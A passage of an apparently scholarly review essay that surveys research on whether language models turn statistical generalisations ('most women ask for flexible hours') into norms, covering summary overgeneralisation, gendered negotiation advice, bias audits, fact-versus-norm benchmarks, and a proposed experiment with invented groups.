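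Human experts were much better than the models at avoiding broad conclusions. For 100 full-length medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists describe new research for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the specialists had generalised in 20% of their summaries, this ratio would mean that the models did so in about 55%.) The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. But these specialists write for other specialists, and summaries by a university press office might have contained more broad conclusions.

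The older models, for which the paper gives separate figures, had a clear tendency to broaden findings but no consistent tendency to turn them into recommendations. Four models each summarised 200 abstracts in response to the simple request. In the 800 summaries, they turned a limited claim into a generic 148 times, a description into a recommendation 19 times, and a recommendation into a description 30 times. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to avoid inaccuracies, they added 17 recommendations and removed 13.

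Some of the added recommendations also went only slightly beyond the source. One abstract supported using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart trouble, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that patients' doctors should consider it as a preferred approach, which the abstract had partly implied. Readers can draw such conclusions themselves. A patient who reads that a drug is effective and safe, for example, has a reason to ask for it. That reason is the drug's effectiveness rather than its popularity, so the patient isn't inferring what is right from what is common.

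Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that post-training partly explains the broad claims, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident statements to hedged ones. This would fit the finding that most newer models generalised more than older ones, but the study included no base models. The researchers also finished testing in March 2025, so the figures describe models that developers have since replaced.

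### How models rate scientific generics

If models write generics so readily, they might also rate them as stronger claims than people do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025; published in *Public Understanding of Science* in 2026) tested this by showing 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic (for example, that statins reduce the risk of heart attacks), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might". The people and models rated on five-point scales how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The table shows how far each group's ratings were above or below laypeople's, after adjusting for the wording.

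| Group | How broadly it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

People who knew the field rated the findings as least general, and the models rated them as more general than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings. They suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate how general these statements are. But the models also gave high ratings to findings that weren't phrased as generics. When a generic was reworded in the past tense, laypeople rated the finding as somewhat less general, while the models' ratings rose relative to laypeople's. This looks more like a tendency to rate published findings highly in general than one specific to generics.

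ChatGPT-5's answers to another question are better evidence that it prefers generics. When asked which wording would best communicate a statistically significant result of medium size, it chose the plain generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") in 52% of its answers, whereas only 6% of people did. Most people preferred "this study suggests", and so did DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5 often justified its choice by pointing out that generics are direct and easy for non-experts to use. None of these questions asked whether anyone should take the treatment.

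### The same question from a woman and a man

Other researchers have looked for group generalisations in advice by sending a model the same question many times and changing only who seems to be asking. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, did this with 86,000 questions about negotiating a job offer. In the larger of their two studies, four models advised candidates with identical qualifications, and only first names and pronouns indicated whether a candidate was a man or a woman.

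All four models recommended that men ask for more money than women. The average difference was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. When the models ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, they placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. In the other study, where the models wrote freely, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women and 89% of the mentions of client work were in advice to men.

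Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 items with caregivers or breadwinners. The more people associated an item with caregivers, the more the models favoured it for women (absolute correlation 0.71), even though none of the candidates had mentioned children or any other priorities.

The study shows that models give advice that fits a generalisation about the user's group, but it doesn't show that the advice comes from a statistic. A model could favour flexible hours for women because it predicts that women want them, because it has picked up the idea that women should put family first, or because it imitates magazine articles that give women this advice. Born and colleagues argue that even if the models accurately predict average preferences, it is still discrimination to apply an average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences.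 That argument is about fairness, and they acknowledge that their design can't identify the mechanism.

The salaries are the more suggestive result. Women might on average prefer flexible hours, but hardly anyone prefers to be paid less for the same job, so the lower figure is hard to explain by women's preferences. It could be based on what women in such jobs earn, in which case the model would be using a group statistic as a target for an individual. It could also reflect a prediction that employers would react badly to women who ask for more. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking the same models what women and men in these jobs earn and checking whether the gap in the advice matches the gap in the estimates.

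Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found similar differences in four earlier models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. The user gave a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between two such users. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. The results don't show why the figures differed, because the prompt told the models to reply with only a dollar amount.

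The differences in that study didn't always disadvantage women. When models marked a user's answers to exam questions, all the significant differences favoured women, even when the answers were wrong. We wouldn't expect this if models simply copied the lower status of women from their training text.

### Differences without an obvious generalisation

Some audits find differences that are hard to explain by any group statistic. *Dr. Bias* (2025), which concerns medical advice for patients of different sexes and ethnic groups, reports that models wrote the most difficult text for Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. This could do real harm, but nobody believes that these patients ought to read more difficult text, and there is no common behaviour that the models could be recommending.

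*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) measured how varied the vocabulary and information were in answers to men's and women's questions about education and jobs. For job questions, GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly on up to 31% of the questions, depending on the measure. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 5% to 9%, when around 5% would be expected by chance at the 5% significance level. These measures don't capture what the advice was, so they could show no difference even if a model told every woman to become a nurse and every man to become an engineer.

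Financial advice in India looks more like the American pay studies. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) found that models directed men towards a broad range of marketable skills, trusts and long-term investment. They more often directed women towards basic or traditionally feminine skills, budgeting and low-risk saving. A generalisation such as "women are careful with money" would produce this advice. But a model could also give it by assuming that women have less money to invest, in which case the advice would rest on a guess about the user's circumstances.

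Not every audit finds a difference between groups. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no disparity by the patient's race or sex in the models it audited. Doctors have a record of such disparities in treating pain, and models that learned from medical text might be expected to show them too. The models differed from one another on whether to offer an opioid and at what dose, and these differences were larger than any effect of the patient's identity. The task was narrow, with a single question and a short answer in a fixed format, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will reproduce every known pattern of human behaviour in its advice.

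*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) comes closer to showing that a model applies a generalisation to an individual. It takes common stereotypes about autistic people and builds scenarios around them in which a user has to choose between two options. It first checks that models change their recommendation when the user claims to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite. It then tests whether disclosing autism, without mentioning the trait, has the same effect as claiming the trait. Suppose a model advises users who dislike company to skip a party and users who enjoy it to go. If it also advises users who only mention that they are autistic to skip the party, it is treating "autistic people dislike company" as true of those users.

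Unlike the pay studies, this design can reveal the generalisation behind a model's advice. But advice to an autistic user to skip the party may be based only on a prediction of what the user would enjoy. Such advice applies a stereotype to an individual, but it need not rest on a norm that autistic people *should* stay at home.

### From "most people do" to "do"

An invented example shows how a statistic can turn into an instruction. Emily, a marketing manager, asks a chatbot what to negotiate in a job offer without stating her priorities. Suppose that 60% of women in her position and 45% of men would rather have flexible hours than company shares.

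The chatbot could truthfully tell Emily that most women in her position ask for flexible hours. Emily can see that this describes other people and that many of them do something else. If the chatbot instead writes "women in your position ask for flexible hours", she can't tell whether the figure is 60% or 95%. The generic statement also suggests that asking for flexible hours is connected to being a woman in this job, which the statistic alone doesn't.

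The next version is "flexible hours are what you ask for in your position". This sounds like Knobe's example about how you behave at a Jewish wedding. It implies that there is a proper way to handle such a negotiation, and that Emily would be wrong to ask for shares. The 60% figure doesn't support this. Finally, the chatbot might just write "ask for flexible hours". This leaves out both the statistic and the word "women", so Emily can't tell that a man with her qualifications would have got different advice.

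Whether any of this is a mistake depends on why other women ask for flexible hours. If they ask because employers in this field readily agree, that is useful for Emily to know too. But if they ask because of their own family lives, their choice is relevant to her only as far as her life resembles theirs, and the chatbot could have asked her whether it does.

The model might also give women and men different advice without applying a norm about women. Suppose it always recommends what most people of the user's gender want, which is flexible hours for women and shares for men. Every woman is then told to ask for flexible hours and every man for shares, so a difference of 15 percentage points in what people want becomes a difference of 100 points in what they are advised. The advice is wrong for 40% of the women and 45% of the men. If women follow it, later surveys will find that nearly all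 of them ask for flexible hours, which will make the advice look better founded than it was.

To test whether a model is guessing Emily's preferences or applying a norm, researchers could have her add that she cares most about shares. A model that was only guessing should then give her the same advice it gives a man who wants shares, but it might keep steering her towards flexible hours if it treats them as the proper choice for a woman. The candidates in Born and colleagues' studies expressed no preferences, so those studies can't distinguish between the two explanations.

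### Generics that aren't norms and norms without generics

A high count of generics would not show that a model writes many norms, because the same generic can describe or instruct, depending on the question. "Koreans pour drinks for their elders" is a description in an answer to someone writing an essay about Korea, but an instruction to someone about to have dinner with Korean in-laws. The audit gave its judge the answer without the question, so the judge could not tell the two apart.

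Some of the generics the study counted probably worked as instructions. Social relations was among the three most frequent topics for all seven countries, and people who post about social relations often want to know how to behave. But nobody asked these people how they understood the answers. It is also unclear what it would mean to ask which generics the model *meant* as norms. A father who tells his son that boys don't cry wants him to stop crying, and a researcher can ask the father what he meant. With a model, it is more useful to ask readers. They could see each generic with the question it answers and say whether it tells them what people do or what they themselves should do.

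A low count of generalisations would not be reassuring either, because advice can treat groups differently without stating one. The advice Born and colleagues collected in their larger study consisted of salary figures and ranked lists. A list that ranks parental leave higher for Emily than for a man with the same qualifications contains no generic and no "should", so a program that searches for generalisations would not flag it.

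## Tests that ask about the same case as fact and as norm

Asking a model both what happens in a case and what ought to happen can reveal more than its advice to someone like Emily does. Three groups did this in 2026. None was studying generics, but their designs come closest to testing whether a model distinguishes what is common from what is right.

### Why a "should" question isn't enough

Suppose a White person and a Black person with the same income and credit score apply for the same flat. One model may answer that the landlord should treat them equally, but predict that landlords will favour the White applicant. Another may answer "equally" to every question about two groups, even the question of who is likely to get the flat. These models differ only in their predictions, so a researcher who asks only what should happen can't tell them apart.

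Asking only for a prediction has the opposite problem. If a model predicts that the White applicant will get the flat, the prediction may only reflect information about discrimination, or the model may also recommend that applicant because landlords usually choose White applicants.

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) ask two questions about every case, one about fact and one about the norm. They released their test, the Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark (NDCB), in November 2026.

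### Who is likely to be picked and who should be

NDCB consists of 697 pairs of candidates in six domains: hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. One candidate belongs to a historically privileged group, usually White men, and the other to a marginalised one, such as working-class Black women. Their records are identical, including the exact numbers. One prompt has the model predict what is most likely to happen in the real world, and the other makes it the final decision-maker and has it judge what should happen.

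In one hiring scenario, two candidates who differ only in race compete for an interview for a field service technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the White candidate when asked who was likely to be picked, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should be picked. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates as equal both times, although the second prompt told it to select one.

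Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers by whether they favoured one candidate or treated both equally. A human checker agreed with it on 98.8% of 720 answers. Bhargava and colleagues then calculated three numbers:

NER = E_norm / N_norm

NLR = E_desc / N_desc

NDS = NER − NLR

The normative engagement rate (NER) is the share of "should" prompts that get an equal verdict, and the normative leakage rate (NLR) is the share of "likely" prompts that do. NDS is the separation between the two rates. It is high when a model treats the candidates equally in its decisions but not in its predictions.

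The sentencing scenarios show why both questions are needed. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recommended equal sentences in every scenario, so both have an NER of 1.00. Opus predicted equal sentences in only 5% of the scenarios, which gives an NDS of 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95. GPT-5.5 predicted equal sentences in all of them, so its NDS is 0.

The table shows each model's average NDS across the six domains. In 255 scenarios, mostly about jobs and flats, the "should" prompt included the instruction "You must select one candidate". The last column gives the result without that instruction.

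| Model | NDS | NDS without the instruction to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.5's negative score comes mainly from the prompt's instruction to select somebody. In hiring, it predicted no difference in any of the 150 scenarios, but with the instruction it selected somebody in 44% of them (0.56 − 1.00 = −0.44). Without the instruction, it treated the candidates equally in all the scenarios where it had previously had to pick one.

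The sentencing results are good evidence that models don't always treat what is common as right. Opus usually predicted a harsher sentence for the marginalised defendant but never recommended one, and no model recommended unequal sentences in more than 2% of these scenarios. However, people have written a great deal condemning discrimination in court, and developers train models to avoid it. So a model could reject unequal sentences and still turn a habit nobody objects to, such as answering e-mail at midnight, into a rule.

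### Order, wording and the standard of equality

The main runs always listed the privileged candidate first. When Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order, the models' ranking by NDS stayed the same, but many of their forced choices changed. On a scale from +1 (every choice favours the privileged candidate) to −1 (every choice favours the marginalised one), Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in hiring with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with the marginalised candidate first. Half the sum of these scores, about −0.11, estimates the effect of the candidates' groups, and half the difference, 0.80, estimates the effect of their position. Sonnet mostly favoured whoever came first, which made it seem to favour privileged applicants in the main runs. All six models tended to favour the candidate listed first.

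In a test on 20 scenarios per domain with a simpler prompt, removing "should" from questions like "what sentence should each defendant get?" changed the average NDS very little, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. So models can sometimes recognise a question about what ought to happen even when it contains no word of obligation, though such words strongly affected how they labelled sentences about duties.

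Removing "likely" from the other question had a much larger effect. GPT-OSS's NDS fell from 0.51 to 0.06 because the model gave many more equal answers to questions like "In the real world, what sentence does each defendant get?" These questions are in the plain present tense, like generics, and Bhargava and colleagues suggest that models drift towards reading them normatively. If they are right, this part of the benchmark bears most directly on generics. But the model may also have given more equal answers because it was no longer prompted to guess.

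The standard of equal treatment is open to dispute, since supporters of affirmative action may think that an employer should choose the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this but say that NDS remains meaningful either way, because it ignores which candidate a model favours. This is only partly true. In the technician example, Opus predicted one candidate and chose the other, which separates prediction from choice about as clearly as a model can. But these answers add nothing to its NDS, because neither was "equal". Opus favoured opposite candidates in 16% of all scenarios.

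NDS doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate either. For two invented applicants with identical records, "there is no way to tell" is a defensible prediction, even if employers favour White applicants on average. GPT-5.5's answers may reflect caution about individual cases rather than an inability to separate facts from norms. Asking how often employers would choose the White applicant in 100 such pairs would be a fairer test of its factual knowledge.

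### Whether reporting is right and whether people do it

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, from April 2026, uses a situation in which people often fail to do what they think is right. Someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating a person badly enough to need hospital care. Six models answered three questions about each of 432 versions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" and "Do you report it in that situation?"

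On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting is right and whether they would report, but only about half the time when asked whether people report. For a burglary by the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people wouldn't do it, because of loyalty. A closer relationship made the models much less likely to predict that people would report, but had little effect on whether they answered that reporting was right.

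The models therefore endorsed reporting even where they predicted that people would stay silent. As with unequal sentences, they could rely on a strong existing norm, so this doesn't show what they would do with a neutral habit. Their answers about themselves are harder to interpret, because a chatbot never has to decide whether to report a sister for breaking into a house. Its "yes" may just be the answer it has learned a good assistant gives.

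The question "Do people report it?" is also generic, so someone who answers "people don't report their own family" could be stating a rule of loyalty. The models' explanations suggest that they were making predictions, but the study didn't compare this wording with "How many people out of 100 report it?"

The evidence that these predictions are accurate is weak. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' answers correlated strongly with theirs. But the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, which is a different question from whether people report it.

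The gap between answers to the two questions also depends on the model. The researchers tested four post-trained versions of OLMo. Two of them called reporting right in about 80% of cases but predicted it in only 11–13%. Another predicted reporting in 75% of cases and called it right in 58%. The researchers left out base models because they needed models that reliably follow instructions, so the comparison can't show whether post-training created the gap.

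In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) described 450 everyday norm violations and asked 871 people what onlookers would do and should do. The answers sometimes differed. For example, people expected onlookers to gossip but didn't think they should.

Six models answered the same questions. The open models greatly overestimated how much acquaintances and coworkers would gossip. When asked what onlookers should do, models tended to switch from gossip to confronting the person, whereas people favoured restraint both when asked what onlookers would do and when asked what they should do. For strangers, people chose "do nothing" 60% of the time. A model can thus answer the two questions differently and still differ from people on both.

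### When treating groups alike is the wrong answer

NDCB counts equal treatment as correct because its candidates are equally qualified. In other cases, a difference between groups matters. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with four sets about facts and four about values. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, and a White American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party while a Lakota tribal member need not. In the other half, the correct answer treats the groups alike.

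They calculate two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the difference matters, A counts the answers that pick the correct group, B those that pick the wrong group and C those that say there is no difference. D and E count the answers that pick either group when the two should get the same treatment. A model that always answers "no difference" has a DiffAware of 0. A model that picks the correct group whenever there is one, but also picks a group in every other question, has a DiffAware of 1 and a CtxtAware of 0.5.

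Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware, even on questions of fact. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Here a norm of equal treatment changes the model's answer about what is common, which is the opposite of treating what is common as right. GPT-5.5's equal predictions in NDCB might have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this.

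Wang and colleagues asked about different cases in the factual and value-based sets, so their questions can't show whether a model separates facts from norms in a single case. The answers to the value-based questions are also disputable. In one set, for example, making greater efforts to recruit Black Americans is scored as correct for occupations where they are underrepresented.

A low score may also partly reflect how researchers ask the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to judge relevance and answer in one step. They had ten models first decide whether group membership should matter, then answer. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Giving the models only definitions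 of the two principles almost always worked less well, so the improvement wasn't just due to a hint that differences can matter.

### Habits and enforced rules

In all these tests, models could rely on norms they already knew. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) removed that advantage by inventing 48 pointless rules, such as including a smiley in each message or replacing "and" with "drendal". A newcomer, played by a small model, had to answer difficult questions alongside two agents who knew the rule. The two agents shared their reasoning if the newcomer followed the rule and otherwise replied only "No response."

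A newcomer that had only a record of earlier conversations rarely learned the rule. It did much better when a second model examined the conversations and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. Results still varied widely, partly because some rules were hard to follow. Even good models struggled to use the word "true" exactly twice, though adding a check mark was easy.

In the most relevant experiment, the other agents had personal habits as well as a shared rule. For example, the rule might require only a smiley, while one agent also wrote everything in lower case. The agents never ignored a newcomer for not sharing a habit, so a careful observer could work out which behaviour the group enforced. The models copied the habits anyway, and those that followed the rule best generally copied most. In one case, the rule required a particular symbol, but the model concluded that every response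 must also contain a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were just habits.

This comes closer than any other result to a model turning "they do this" into "one must do this". Children who heard about Hibbles didn't turn one individual's habit into a rule in the same way. But the researchers had told the models to look for a rule, so the models may have listed every pattern they found. Copying everything is also a sensible strategy for a newcomer who doesn't know which behaviour matters.

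To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues limited responses to 200 words and gave the other agents habits like opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models seem to have kept copying, since their accuracy and their success in following the real rule fell steeply. This makes deliberate caution a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models interpreted the sonnet as a requirement. They may just have been imitating the style of the messages they were given.

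### A proposed test of generic wording

None of these experiments compares "most people do this" with "people do this", so none can show what a generic adds. Nobody has yet carried out the design proposed below. It would require only asking existing models questions, unlike an experiment that trains them on documents about Hibbles. Model fees would probably be low, since they came to about $200 for the whole whistleblowing study.

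Each item would describe an invented group with a harmless habit. The group would need a new name, because current models have probably read about Hibbles and Zarpies. In this example, the group is the Tovins, most of whom never wear green. Researchers would vary three things independently:

- **Wording.** A speaker says "Tovins don't wear green", "a Tovin doesn't wear green", "most Tovins don't wear green" or, about one person, "Rell doesn't wear green".
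- **Prevalence.** The text says that 60 or 90 out of 100 Tovins never wear green, or gives no figure. "Most" is true for both figures.
- **Situation.** Rell, a Tovin, is putting on either a green scarf, which doesn't match the remark, or a grey one, which does.

This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions. The test also needs two controls. The first gives the model only the figure, without anyone's remark, which would show whether a high prevalence is enough to produce a norm. The second states that the Tovins have a rule against green. If a model's answers treat breaking even this rule as acceptable, the model may be avoiding judgment altogether.

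The model would answer each of these questions in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next:

1. Out of 100 Tovins, how many never wear green?
2. Should Tovins avoid wearing green?
3. The next day Osk, another Tovin, wears a green hat. Has Osk done anything wrong?
4. What was the speaker telling Rell?

The last question tests whether the model recognises the norm, whether or not its answers endorse it. Researchers should also phrase each question in several ways, change the order of any answer options and allow "I can't tell", because order, single words and forced choices strongly affected NDCB's results.

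Researchers could include base models by giving them the same text followed by "Has Osk done anything wrong?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Post-trained models would get both this plain text and the usual chat format. The test depends on how a model's answers change between versions of the text, so a base model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 in every version shows a general tendency to say "yes" rather than a norm about green. People in more than one country should answer the same questions, since judgments of Hibbles differed between countries.

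### One item, worked through

Suppose the text says that 90 out of 100 Tovins never wear green. Rell is putting on a green scarf when his aunt says, "Tovins don't wear green." A model that has understood the figure will answer the first question with 90. The other answers would indicate how it reads the generic:

| What the aunt was telling Rell | Whether Osk did wrong | What this would indicate |
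|---|---|---|
| What Tovins usually wear | No | A descriptive reading |
| To take off the scarf | No | The model recognises the norm but doesn't adopt it |
| To take off the scarf | Yes, but not after "most Tovins" or the figure alone | The model takes the norm from the generic |
| Either answer | Yes, even without a remark, and more often at 90 than at 60 | The model treats what is common as right |

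A "yes" to the question about Osk could mean that Osk broke a Tovin custom or that the model itself disapproves. To distinguish these meanings, researchers should also ask whether Osk did wrong by the Tovins' standards. The question of whether Tovins should avoid green helps too. If a model answers that Osk broke a custom but that Tovins needn't avoid green, it is reporting the norm without endorsing it.

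Some invented results show how to separate the effects. Suppose that without any remark, a model answers that Osk did wrong 4% of the time when 60 Tovins avoid green and 6% of the time when 90 do. When 90 avoid green and Rell's scarf is green, the share is 10% after "most Tovins don't wear green" and 35% after the generic. Higher prevalence then adds only 2 percentage points, while replacing "most" with the generic adds 25. This would fit Lemeire's observation that the norm fades when a speaker adds a quantity word. If the share after the generic fell to 12% when Rell's scarf was grey, most of the generic's effect would depend on the aunt having something to object to, as Felka's account suggests.

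In further versions, the aunt would take back part of what her remark conveys by adding "but many do" or "but nothing is wrong with those who do". The model would judge whether she had contradicted herself and answer the question about Osk again. If the model reads the generic as a norm, "but many do" should hardly change its answer about Osk, because people can break a rule without abolishing it, but "but nothing is wrong with those who do" should remove the norm. If the model reads the generic as a description, "but many do" should lower its estimate of how many Tovins avoid green, and the other addition should change little.

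"Many" isn't a strong test by itself, since a generic allows exceptions. "Tovins don't wear green, but most do" would be stronger, because it is hard to accept as a description but makes sense as a complaint. It would work only in versions without a figure, because in the others it could conflict with the 90.

The additions could also help show where the norm comes from. If the norm is an implicature, the aunt can add "but nothing is wrong with those who do" without contradicting herself. If it is part of the sentence's literal meaning, as it would be on Hesni's account of bare plurals, the addition should sound like a contradiction. A model's answer would show which account fits the model's use of generics, but it wouldn't settle how people understand them.

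If Leslie is right that the norm in "boys don't cry" depends on the social role of boys, invented groups have a disadvantage. Tovins have no role, so a model might be right to read "Tovins don't wear green" as stating no ideal. Researchers could give the group a role that makes the habit relevant in half the items, for example by saying that the Tovins lead the valley's funerals. If the model blamed Osk only in those items, that would support Leslie's account as a description of how that model reads generics. It would also mean that a test using only groups without roles could miss the norm in sentences about boys, nurses and mothers.
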